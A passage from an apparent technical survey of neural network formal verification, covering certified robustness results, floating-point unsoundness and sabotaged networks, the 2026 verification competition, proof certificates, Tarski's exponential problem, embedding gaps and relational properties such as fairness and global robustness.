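| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

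The first network classifies 83.54% of the unchanged pictures correctly, and 66.04% are proven to stay correctly classified under any change of up to two grey levels per colour value. Training for a region four times as wide in every direction greatly reduces accuracy, even on unchanged pictures.

A timeout counts against certified accuracy, although the network may well be robust at that picture. Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (5%) timed out. For the wide network at 2/255, the rate was 14.33%. If that network were robust at all the pictures that timed out, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, and the same assumption would give the normal network 72.62%. The table therefore shows which of the two networks the verifier could prove more about in the time allowed, but not which is more robust.

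Kaulen also made a competition benchmark from 60 of these tasks, deliberately including 18 that had timed out. The winner settled 38.

### Which numbers the quantifier ranges over

The formula "for all x in D" does not specify what kind of number x is or what arithmetic is used to compute N(x). Most of the methods described so far assume real numbers and real arithmetic. A deployed network uses fixed-width arithmetic, often with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of significant digits.

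Restricting x to numbers that a machine can store is harmless to a proof. A claim that holds for every real number in a box also holds for the storable ones among them. The trouble comes from the other change, because the machine computes a slightly different function. Take a network with one input and the output

(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

In real arithmetic the output is x, so it is above 0.5 for every x from 0.75 to 1. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so from 2²⁴ (16,777,216) upward it can represent only even whole numbers. The machine therefore rounds the sum in brackets back to 16,777,216 and outputs 0 for every x in this range, so the claim is false everywhere in the region in floating-point arithmetic.

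*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses this sum with x = 1. The output is correctly 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and also in 32-bit arithmetic if the machine subtracts the two large numbers before adding x. Floating-point results thus depend on the order of additions, which the network's weights do not specify.

Such a failure can also occur with small numbers. Over the real numbers, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic. SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but at roughly 15.00000286 the result is 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input gives a number that the machine has to round up, which makes the denominator slightly too large and the quotient too small.

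The difference here is in the eighth decimal place, and most properties hold by a larger margin than that. Whether rounding matters to a proof depends on how close the network comes to violating the specification inside the region.

### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can look for the places where there is no such room. They took pictures at which the verifier MIPVerify had proved a classifier robust, and darkened each one until reducing its brightness by a further ten-millionth would have made the proof fail. They then used the verifier to find the point in the region where the correct label had the smallest lead, and tried tiny random changes to that point until the network gave a wrong label.

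They tried this with 32 pictures from each of two data sets, on five implementations of the network's convolution layers, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Each success is a counterexample inside a region that supposedly contained none. They succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases for the implementation with the largest rounding errors, which uses a faster method of convolution.

Jia and Rinard reject the use of a safety margin, such as proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough, and an attacker who can alter the network can magnify the rounding errors. Loose bounds give some accidental protection. The incomplete verifier CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the darkened handwritten digits, since its bounds require the correct class to have a larger lead. But Jia and Rinard also built a network on which CROWN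 was wrong.

Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, so the computed range is guaranteed to contain the result in real arithmetic. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness. They proved that it does not imply practical soundness, which requires the range to contain every result that the deployed program can produce.

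To demonstrate this, they added neurons that compute sums like the one above to a classifier of handwritten digits, and used the result to switch the network between its normal labels and wrong ones. One version had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's labels depended on the order of additions. On the same GPU with the same software, it labelled 0.11% of the pictures correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

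Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on these networks. All of them missed the switch that reacts to precision, which was always set to activate at a precision different from the verifier's. They also all missed the best-hidden of three switches that react to order, although none of the tested environments activated it. These networks were sabotaged, and an honestly trained one is unlikely to contain such a sum. The result matters most to someone who relies on a verifier to vet networks from an untrusted supplier.

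Interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed program. The program must therefore always add in the same order, which fast GPU software often does not do.

A more direct approach is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small verification tasks in C with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They ran eight general software verifiers on these tasks, all of which model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the tasks, an incorrect one for 3%, and none for the rest. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. At present, users can obtain proofs about large idealised networks, but can attempt proofs about exact code only for very small ones.

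### How hard is the exact problem?

In fixed-width arithmetic, every quantifier over inputs has a finite range. A single 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough to check one by one, and Manino and colleagues established some of their correct answers by doing so. An image has far too many possible values to check this way.

Alsmann and colleagues' NP-completeness result for fixed-width arithmetic applies when linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs and outputs. The problem stays in NP when the network's weights already have the fixed width, because an input then has few digits and a computer can check it by running the network once with the same rounding. It stays NP-hard because the translation from 3-SAT needs only simple weights such as 1 and ½, which any reasonable number format stores exactly.

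An earlier result seems to contradict this. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verification is PSPACE-hard for quantised networks, which use numbers of very few bits to save memory and time. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE-hard problems are much harder than those in NP.

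Two features of their problem account for the difference. First, their specifications can refer to individual bits. The specification "the last bit of the output is 1" picks out every second number, which no list of linear inequalities can do. Second, the number of bits is given as a separate part of the question. A width of 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write, but a single input of that width has a million bits, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the question. With linear specifications, there is a short counterexample whenever there is any, but specifications about bits can exclude all the short ones.

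Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to quantisation, since checking a bit-level specification without a network is only NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer specification language, but their theorems suggest that it takes both, because the problem is NP-complete for bit-level specifications with a fixed width and for linear specifications with the width as a separate input. Real hardware uses fixed widths such as 8, 16 or 32 bits, so the PSPACE result does not describe the usual practical case.

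Verifying a network with rounding is harder in practice than verifying a real-valued one, even though the two problems are in the same complexity class. Rounding turns the two straight pieces of a ReLU into a staircase whose number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits. The linear methods that work well for real-valued networks become very inefficient on this staircase.

### Wrong answers in the competition

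Rounding also affects how the competition judges counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that exceeded the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance, which in effect enlarged the input region. One tool could therefore correctly prove the property on the original region while another found an accepted counterexample just outside it.

In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie inside the region, with no tolerance. The organisers ran the network on it with one fixed version of a standard program and checked the output. If the output broke the specification, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had reported a proof lost 150 points. If the output only came within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that reported the counterexample kept its points, but the result did not count against other tools. The standard program also rounds, so in the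 closest cases the outcome still depends on the choice of program.

Eight of the thirteen tools gave answers that the organisers counted as incorrect. The newcomer Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. These counts include both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer traced much of its poor result to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples to a file, which is much less dangerous than a false proof.

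A false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had already removed the instances for which they could find a counterexample. No other tool found one in the remaining instances, and ACT received full marks. Its proofs may all be correct, but this benchmark was unlikely to expose a mistake. SobolBox received credit for 204 proofs although it only samples and optimises over points in the region. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

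Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. One encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks. Four tools, including the top two, got all 100 right. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that the usual gradient-based search is unlikely to find. SuperSimple, which relies on that search, found none of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 and proved 14 other instances, but it got the remaining one of the 60 wrong. The penalty put it behind Vibecheck, which solved 53 and made no mistakes.

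### Proofs that another program can check

Such tests can reveal bugs in a verifier, but they cannot show that a particular proof is right. For that, the verifier can record the steps of its proof in a certificate, which a much simpler program then checks. A counterexample needs no separate certificate, because anyone can run the network on it.

For a proof, the certificate follows the verifier's case splits. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes it as a tree in which each branching point is a split and each end point carries a short proof that its case is impossible. The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives a complete example. To prove that y ≤ 1.5 for x from −1 to 1, suppose that y > 1.5 and split at zero:

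- If x ≥ 0, then y = x. Adding this to x ≤ 1 and y > 1.5 gives 1.5 < 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then y = −x. Adding this to −x ≤ 1 and y > 1.5 gives 1.5 < 1.

Both cases end in a contradiction. In general, the certificate lists a multiplier for each inequality, and the checker confirms that the weighted sum of the inequalities is a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear inequalities have no solution. The check does not depend on how the verifier found them, so the verifier can be arbitrarily complicated or written mostly by an AI model.

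However, the checker has to be reliable. The verifier Marabou produces certificates, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, which can introduce the errors the checker should detect. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of exact fractions, which a checker can add without rounding. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first checker for neural network proofs that has itself been proved correct, and calls for similar checkers for more verifiers.

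Size is another obstacle, because the tree needs an end point for every case the verifier closed. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of end points can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The competition does not yet require certificates, but its organisers name them as a long-term goal.

Exact certificates protect against bugs and rounding in the verifier, but they protect against rounding in the deployed network only if the inequalities describe it too. For the network (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216, a checker could correctly accept a certificate that the output is above 0.5 even though a 32-bit machine would output 0.

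## From the surroundings of one input to all inputs

Robustness benchmarks mostly use a small box around one data point. Engineers would often prefer a proof that covers every situation in which a device has to work, or every possible input. Widening the region generally makes proofs slower. Whether an exact answer is possible even in principle depends more on the network's activation function than on the size of the region.

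### A whole operating range: ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its prototype networks have few enough inputs for proofs over large regions of the input space. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

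The operating range is itself a box. The distance runs from 0 to 60,760 feet, and both angles cover the full circle. The aircraft's speed lies between 100 and 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder's between 0 and 1,200.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. One took them four and a half days to prove on 41 networks. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 or more. The region where this applies includes every possible angle but only 8% of the distances and 5% of each range of speeds, so it fills about 0.02% of the operating range.

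Another of their properties, which covers the full range of all five inputs, is that the network should never advise a strong turn if the aircraft are far from losing vertical separation. Reluplex timed out on this property, but Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all the ACAS Xu instances, including this one, in the 2026 competition.

No result for this box covers an intruder at 61,000 feet. However, a program can check the five inputs against their limits before it runs the network, and switch to another rule if any input is out of range. With that check, a bounded proof covers every case in which the aircraft uses the network's output.

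### Every real input to a ReLU network

For a ReLU network, the region can also be unbounded. For example, the earlier network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) satisfies y ≥ 0 for every real x. Since y equals x when x ≥ 0 and −x when x ≤ 0, a counterexample would have to satisfy either "x ≥ 0 and x < 0" or "x ≤ 0 and −x < 0", and neither pair has a solution. The claim y ≤ 1.5 holds on the interval from −1 to 1 but not on the whole real line, because y = 2 at x = 2.

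The same method works for any ReLU network, because such a network has finitely many linear pieces, even if some of them extend forever. Alsmann and colleagues let any list of linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs. The list can describe a half-line such as x ≥ 0, or be empty, which allows every input. The proof that the problem is in NP works by fixing which ReLUs are active and then solving one linear program, and neither step requires the inputs to be bounded.

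One can calculate a sufficient bound on the inputs in advance. A solvable linear program always has a solution that can be written in a limited number of digits, so if a ReLU network violates a linear specification anywhere, it also does so inside a box whose size depends only on the written length of the network and the specification. The specification therefore holds for all real inputs exactly when it holds in that box. The box is finite but can be extremely large, since a number with a thousand binary digits can be around 10³⁰¹.

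Such a box is of little use to verifiers that rely on bound propagation, because their bounds loosen as the region grows. With no limits at all, the upper line for a ReLU disappears. To stay above the ReLU for very negative z, a line needs a slope of zero or less, but for very large z it needs a slope of at least 1. The lower line αz needs no limits, though, and for y ≥ 0 it is enough. Using the same α for both ReLUs gives

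y ≥ αx + α(−x) = 0

which proves the claim for every real x without splitting.

The usual trouble with unbounded claims about trained networks is that they are false. Far enough along any ray, a ReLU network becomes exactly linear, and nothing in training forces its slope out there to be right. For the approximate maximum function N, every input (t, 0) with t > 0 gives the output 1.0783t + 0.07, while the correct answer is t. The error is about 0.15 at t = 1 and 78 at t = 1,000. (Global robustness, which compares pairs of inputs, fails for a different reason: a continuous classifier that uses two labels has to change its label somewhere.)

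### Sigmoid, tanh and the exponential function

The sigmoid function σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1. Neither has linear pieces, so specifying which neurons are active no longer reduces the question to linear programs.

One can still write the question as a formula about real numbers. The equation y = σ(x) holds exactly when

(eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ

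If a verifier replaces every sigmoid in this way, its query contains only addition, multiplication, comparisons and the exponential function. Without the exponential function, Alfred Tarski's algorithm from the 1940s would settle any such query, because it covers all sentences about real numbers with addition, multiplication and order, even if their quantifiers have no bounds. No one knows whether an algorithm still exists once the exponential function is added. This question is known as Tarski's exponential function problem and has been open since the 1950s.

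A positive solution to Tarski's problem would give an exact verification algorithm for sigmoid and tanh networks. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves a converse for networks that may also use a rarer activation function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). A sound and complete verifier for such networks would solve Tarski's problem.

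Their proof builds the logarithm out of activation functions. For x ≥ 1, ln x is simply NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, take a network with inputs a and b that computes σ(a) and tanh(b), and let the specification require both to equal x. This forces

a = ln x − ln(1 − x)

2b = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)

and so a − 2b + NLReLU(x) = ln x. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which lets a query express the product of any two numbers once the signs are treated case by case. From products and logarithms the query can then express the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had already shown that an algorithm for real arithmetic with this one function would give an algorithm for real arithmetic with the full exponential.

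In exp(1/(1 + x²)), the input to the exponential is always between 0 and 1. So the difficulty does not come from exponentials of huge numbers, and limiting the inputs to each exponential does not remove it.

The converse currently depends on NLReLU. For networks that use only sigmoid and tanh, nobody has shown that exact verification is as hard as Tarski's problem, so an algorithm for them might exist even if Tarski's problem has a negative answer. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result by Ivanov and colleagues that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

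Tarski's problem still appears to be open as of October 2026. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns n complex numbers, none of which is a sum of rational multiples of the others. It states that among these numbers and their exponentials, at least n are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them. For 1 and e, the conjecture would imply that no such equation connects e and eᵉ. A decision algorithm needs such facts because calculating more digits can show that an expression is not zero, but never that it is exactly zero.

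*On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, March 2026) gives a new proof of Macintyre and Wilkie's result but also assumes Schanuel's conjecture. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (October 2026), a paper on graph neural networks, still lists it as a conjecture. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) likewise describes the decidability of the real numbers with exponentiation as a conjecture of Tarski's. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from OpenAI's large October release of AI-written mathematics, has no entry on this problem among its logic results.

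### What an error margin changes

Verifiers prove properties of sigmoid networks in practice, but they are not guaranteed to always finish. On a bounded region, only one kind of case prevents this guarantee.

Suppose the property is F(x) > 0 for every x in a closed box, where F is a sigmoid network. F is continuous, so it has a minimum on the box. If the minimum is positive, a verifier that keeps halving the box will eventually prove the property, provided that it calculates precisely enough. If the minimum is negative, a fine enough search will find a counterexample. The verifier can run forever only if the minimum is exactly zero.

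An unbounded region has no such guarantee. For every real x, σ(x) > 0, but it approaches zero as x becomes very negative, so it has no smallest value and the property holds by no fixed margin. Between −10 and 10, the smallest value is σ(−10), or about 0.000045.

The 2012 theorem by Gao and colleagues on bounded quantifiers and error margins covers every real function that a computer can approximate to any desired accuracy, including exponentials and sines. To state it, write each inequality with zero on the right, as t > 0 or t ≥ 0. For a positive number δ, the δ-weakening of a sentence replaces each of these zeros with −δ, which makes the sentence slightly easier to satisfy. The limits on the quantifiers stay the same. For example,

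∃x ∈ D, t(x) ≥ 0 becomes ∃x ∈ D, t(x) ≥ −δ

Given a sentence with only bounded quantifiers and any positive δ, their algorithm always stops with one of these answers:

- "False": the sentence is false.
- "δ-true": the δ-weakening of the sentence is true.

Sometimes both are correct, and then the algorithm may return either.

A verifier checks the sentence ∃x ∈ D, F(x) ≤ 0, which states that a counterexample exists. Its δ-weakening is ∃x ∈ D, F(x) ≤ δ. The answer "false" means that no counterexample exists, and this proof is exact. The answer "δ-true" means only that F is at most δ somewhere in D, so it doesn't distinguish a property that fails from one that holds by a margin of δ or less.

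For the property σ(x) > 0 on the interval from −10 to 10, a margin of δ = 0.0001 is too large. Since σ(−10) is smaller than δ, the algorithm may answer "δ-true" although the property holds. With δ = 0.00001, the weakened sentence is false, so the algorithm has to return a proof. Reducing δ does not always help, however. The sum σ(x) + σ(−x) equals 1 for every x, so the property σ(x) + σ(−x) ≥ 1 holds with equality, and the algorithm in the paper returns "δ-true" however small δ is.

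The algorithm estimates the minimum of F with an error below δ/4. If the estimate is at least δ/2, the true minimum is above δ/4, which proves the property. If the estimate is lower, the true minimum is below 3δ/4, so F is less than δ somewhere. For sentences with several quantifiers, the algorithm takes a minimum for each "for all" and a maximum for each "there is", which again leaves one number to estimate.

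The estimate is possible because x is bounded. The slope of σ is never more than ¼, so its value cannot change much between neighbouring points of a fine grid. For δ = 0.00001, about a million evenly spaced points are enough to cover the interval from −10 to 10, while the whole real line would need infinitely many.

Gao and colleagues also give an example in which a margin does not help because the quantifier is unbounded. Choose a computer program and define a number a as follows. If the program never stops, a = 0. If it first stops at step s, a = 2 × 2⁻ˢ. Anyone can calculate a to any desired accuracy by running the program for long enough. Now consider the sentence

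∃x, a·x = 1

It is true exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs. If the program stops at step 100, a = 2⁻⁹⁹ is tiny, but a·x is still 1 when x = 2⁹⁹. If x must stay below a fixed limit, a·x is also tiny for such an a, and the margin makes it possible to answer without determining whether a is exactly zero. A bound without the margin is not enough either. The sentence a = 0 has no quantifiers, so it is trivially bounded, but an algorithm that decided it would also decide whether the program stops.

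These examples use functions chosen to be difficult. In real arithmetic with only the sine function added, exact questions with unbounded "there is" quantifiers are undecidable. Gao and colleagues left open whether a bound or a margin alone would be enough.

The margin also makes the complexity manageable. For bounded "there is" questions with exponentials and sines, the relaxed problem is NP-complete, and in that respect no harder than exact verification of ReLU networks. Isac and colleagues get a similar result with a different method. They add a few neurons and one extra input to a network so that the new output can reach zero or more exactly when the original network can meet a given specification. The relaxed question, whether the new output can reach −ε or more, is then NP-complete.

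The error a given δ allows depends on how the engineer writes the formula. F > 0 and 1000·F > 0 are equivalent, but with the second, the same δ allows only a thousandth as much error in F. The error also depends on whether the formula treats the network as one function or gives each neuron its own equation, because in the second case the weakening loosens every equation. If three neurons in a row each multiply their input by 10, and each equation can be off by δ, the final output can be off by 100δ + 10δ + δ = 111δ. Isac and colleagues regard tolerance at every neuron as the more intuitive definition of approximate verification, but their construction allows it only at the output, and they leave the relation between the two to future work.

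In a 2014 paper on systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, Gao and colleagues argue that the loss is acceptable. A physical system always undergoes small disturbances, so if a disturbance of size δ would make it unsafe, its engineers should treat it as unsafe already. This argument is convincing when δ is no larger than the disturbances the system will meet. For example, if a classifier's top two scores differ by less than a millionth, rounding in the deployed program might reverse their order anyway. But a "δ-true" result is only a reason for caution, because it does not come with an input that breaks the property.

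### How much of the input space the boxes cover

ACAS Xu has five inputs, and a single box can contain all their useful values. Image classifiers are very different. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that a verifier proved robustness with ε = 2/255 for all 10,000 test pictures. Each box would have sides of at most 4/255, so together the boxes would fill at most

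10,000 × (4/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻⁵⁵³⁹

of the unit cube, the set of all possible inputs. The true share is smaller if boxes overlap. Counting only pictures with whole grey levels hardly changes the result. Each box allows at most five of the 256 levels for each colour value, which gives a share of about 10⁻⁵²⁴⁷.

With larger boxes, at ε = 8/255, the share is still only about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰. One box would have to span 99.85% of the range of every colour value to fill even 1% of the cube.

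One objection is that volume is the wrong measure. A random point in the cube looks like television static and has no right label. Photographs make up a tiny part of the cube, and a network that is reliable on photographs may be all anyone needs. On this view, 10⁻⁵⁵³⁹ reflects the geometry of 3,072 dimensions more than the value of the proofs.

The objection is fair, but it doesn't lead to a better region. To prove something for all natural pictures, an engineer would need a formula for which points of the cube are natural pictures. Nobody has one, for the same reason that nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a dog". The boxes around test pictures don't cover all natural pictures, because a new photograph will almost never lie within two grey levels of a test picture at every pixel and in every colour.

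The test pictures do support a statistical estimate. Kaulen's normal-width network for ε = 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 pictures. If future pictures are drawn independently from the same source as the test pictures, the verifier should succeed on about 65% to 67% of them under the same conditions. Each success would still require its own proof, made after the picture arrives. The estimate doesn't apply to inputs from other sources, such as a camera with a dirty lens or an attacker, who can submit random noise.

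Another approach is to train a generator, a second network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture, and verify the generator and the classifier together for every list in a box. The box has few dimensions, and most of the pictures generated from it may look natural. But the quantifier ranges only over those pictures, and no proof connects them to the pictures a camera will take.

### Boxes of sentence embeddings

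This mismatch is easier to see with text. The small text classifiers in the 2026 competition come from the safeNLP benchmark. One of their tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is supposed to reflect its meaning, and a further step shortens this list to 30 numbers. The verifier checks only the small network that receives these 30 numbers.

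Write E for the conversion from sentences to numbers and N for the small network. The engineer would like to prove that

for every sentence s that means the same as s₀, N(E(s)) gives the right label

whereas the verifier proves that

∀x ∈ B, N(x) gives the right label

where B is a box of embeddings meant to stand for s₀ and its rewordings. Researchers call the difference between the box and the sentences the embedding gap.

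A made-up example with two numbers per sentence shows how the gap arises. Suppose that E places three sentences as follows:

| Sentence | Embedding |
|---|---|
| "Are you a robot?" | (0.50, 0.20) |
| "Am I talking to a machine?" | (0.56, 0.24) |
| "Is your vacuum cleaner a robot?" | (0.53, 0.22) |

A box of half-width 0.02 around "Are you a robot?" leaves out the reworded question, so a proof for that box does not cover it. Any box that contains both questions also contains the question about the vacuum cleaner, because both of its numbers lie between the other two questions' numbers. If a verifier proves that the whole box receives the label "asks about being a robot", it has proved that the classifier mislabels the vacuum cleaner question. Enlarging the box brings in more rewordings but can also bring in more sentences with other meanings.

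Counterexamples have a related weakness. The box B contains infinitely many points, and most of them are not the embedding of any sentence a person would write. A verifier may therefore correctly find that N gives the wrong label at a point that no user's input could produce. People can look at a counterexample if it is a picture, but if it is an embedding, somebody has to search for a sentence whose embedding is at or near the point, and there may be none.

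The leading verifiers settle every safeNLP instance, so proofs are no longer the bottleneck at this size. A tighter region, such as a tilted box or a union of small boxes, can fit the known rewordings more closely, and the competition's format already allows several boxes in one specification. But these regions are all fitted to collected sentences, so a new rewording can still fall outside them.

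## Properties that compare inputs, mix quantifiers or count

Local robustness concerns single runs of a network, but some requirements only make sense for two runs. Banerjee, Xu and Singh (2024), in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that predicts house prices, which should never give a house a lower price for having more rooms. The formula for this property, monotonicity, has two variables:

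∀x, x′ ∈ D (if x′ has at least as many rooms as x and is otherwise the same, then N(x′) ≥ N(x))

Fairness and global robustness can take the same form. A fairness property might require two loan applicants who differ only in gender to get the same decision. Global robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label.

### Two copies of one network

A verifier can check such a property by treating x and x′ as one longer input and feeding it to two copies of the network side by side. The claim about two runs then becomes an ordinary claim about one run of a larger network.

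The true maximum of two numbers never falls when one of them rises, so ideally the approximate maximum function N shouldn't either. To check this for the first input on the box from 1 to 10, an engineer gives two copies of N the inputs (x₁, x₂) and (x₁′, x₂), with x₁ ≤ x₁′, and searches for a case where N(x₁′, x₂) < N(x₁, x₂). For example, N(4, 9) is 9.0256 but N(5, 9) is 9.0208. N stays within 0.1 of the larger input throughout this box, so a network can satisfy a property of single input points everywhere in a region and still violate one that compares two points there.

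The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs and so squares the number of combinations, from 8 to 64 for N. A verifier that bounds each copy separately also loses the information that the two inputs are close. For example, on the interval from −1 to 1, the output of g(x) = ReLU(x + ½) − ReLU(x − ½) ranges from 0 to 1. Even perfect bounds on the separate copies allow a difference of 1, so they cannot prove that the outputs differ by at most 0.1 whenever the inputs do.

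Propagating the difference itself works better. Suppose x′ − x lies between 0 and 0.1. A ReLU never decreases and never grows faster than its input, so ReLU(x′ + ½) − ReLU(x + ½) also lies between 0 and 0.1, and so does the difference for the other ReLU. Since g(x′) − g(x) is one of these differences minus the other, it lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which proves the claim without splitting. Banerjee and colleagues' verifier, RaVeN, combines such difference bounds with ordinary bounds on each copy.

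If the difference bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split on whether a neuron's value is larger in the first or second copy, instead of on whether a single ReLU is active. On 817 problems, this solved more instances than splitting on individual ReLUs, and solved them faster. The method is incomplete because, even when the verifier knows which copy has the larger value, the difference after the ReLU can be anything from zero to the full difference before it.

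### Why plain global robustness fails

A classifier that uses more than one label on a box cannot be globally robust there, however small ε is. If inputs a and b in the box have different labels, the straight line from a to b can be divided into enough steps that each is no longer than ε. The label must differ between the two ends of at least one step, and those two inputs are a counterexample.

This applies to every classifier that uses two or more labels, continuous or not, as long as its inputs can vary in small steps. If an input is a category, such as employed or unemployed, the label can differ between categories without breaking the property.

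One solution is to leave labels out. Fukuda and colleagues define global robustness as a limit on how much an output number can change, the property that g satisfied above. This definition suits controllers such as adaptive cruise control, which should not react very differently to two similar traffic situations.

### Exempting low-confidence inputs

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, keep the labels but exempt inputs on which the network is unsure. Classifiers usually convert their scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, using the softmax function, which divides e^score for each label by the sum of these values over all labels. The largest of the resulting numbers is the network's confidence. With a threshold κ, the property becomes

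∀x, x′ ∈ D (if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε and the confidence at x is above κ, then x and x′ get the same label)

For example, let a network with one input x give label A the score x and label B the score 0. The label changes at x = 0, and the confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is more than ln 3 (about 1.10) from 0. With κ = 0.75, the property holds for every ε up to ln 3. It fails for ε = 1.5, because 1.1 gets label A with confidence above 0.75 while −0.4 gets label B. In effect, the property requires a strip of low confidence at least ε wide on each side of every boundary.

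ReLU verifiers cannot handle softmax directly, so Athavale and colleagues replaced it with a piecewise-linear approximation and ran two copies of the network in the verifier Marabou. They tested four networks with up to 50 neurons, trained on tabular data about people. The network that rates credit risk was robust only for confidences above about 0.75. The other three, which predict income, reoffending and bar exam results, were verified as robust at thresholds above 0.5 in 50 seconds or less.

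Those three passes are less reassuring than they seem. With two labels, as in the income and bar exam networks, the confidence is never below 0.5. If such a network passed at every threshold above 0.5, only exact ties would be exempt, and the walk from a to b would apply again. Unless a whole band of inputs were tied, the network would have to give the same label to everyone in the same categories. The tests used a limited set of thresholds, so the networks may not be that extreme. However, the bar exam network's 94% accuracy does not rule out such uniform labels if most students pass.

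The same method checks fairness if the two inputs differ in a sensitive attribute. With ethnicity as that attribute, it found a counterexample for the reoffending network at a confidence threshold of 0.99 and, after nearly three hours, a proof of fairness at 0.999. The softmax approximation can be off by about 0.17 for a network with three labels, like this one, so Athavale and colleagues ran the network on the counterexample and measured a true confidence of 0.969. The network is therefore fair at confidences above 0.999 and unfair at thresholds below 0.969, but its fairness between those values is unknown. The approximation error grows with the number of labels, which limits the method to about five labels.

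A confidence threshold also makes the property trivially true for networks whose confidence never reaches it. Dividing both scores in the one-input example by 100 changes no label, but it keeps the confidence at or below 0.525 on the interval from −10 to 10. With κ = 0.75, the property then holds for every ε because no input meets its condition. As with an empty input region, an engineer can guard against this by finding an input that meets the condition.

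Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, propose a weaker, symmetric property that requires equal labels only if the network is confident at both inputs. In the one-input example, this property holds for ε up to about 2.2, twice the previous limit. It makes sense if a person reviews every low-confidence case, but it misses real failures if the system acts on all its labels.

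Their tool, TwoSafe, tracks the difference between the two runs. With a time limit of two hours and thresholds from 0.6 to 0.99, it obtained these results:

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Lowest κ proved, original property | Lowest κ proved, symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
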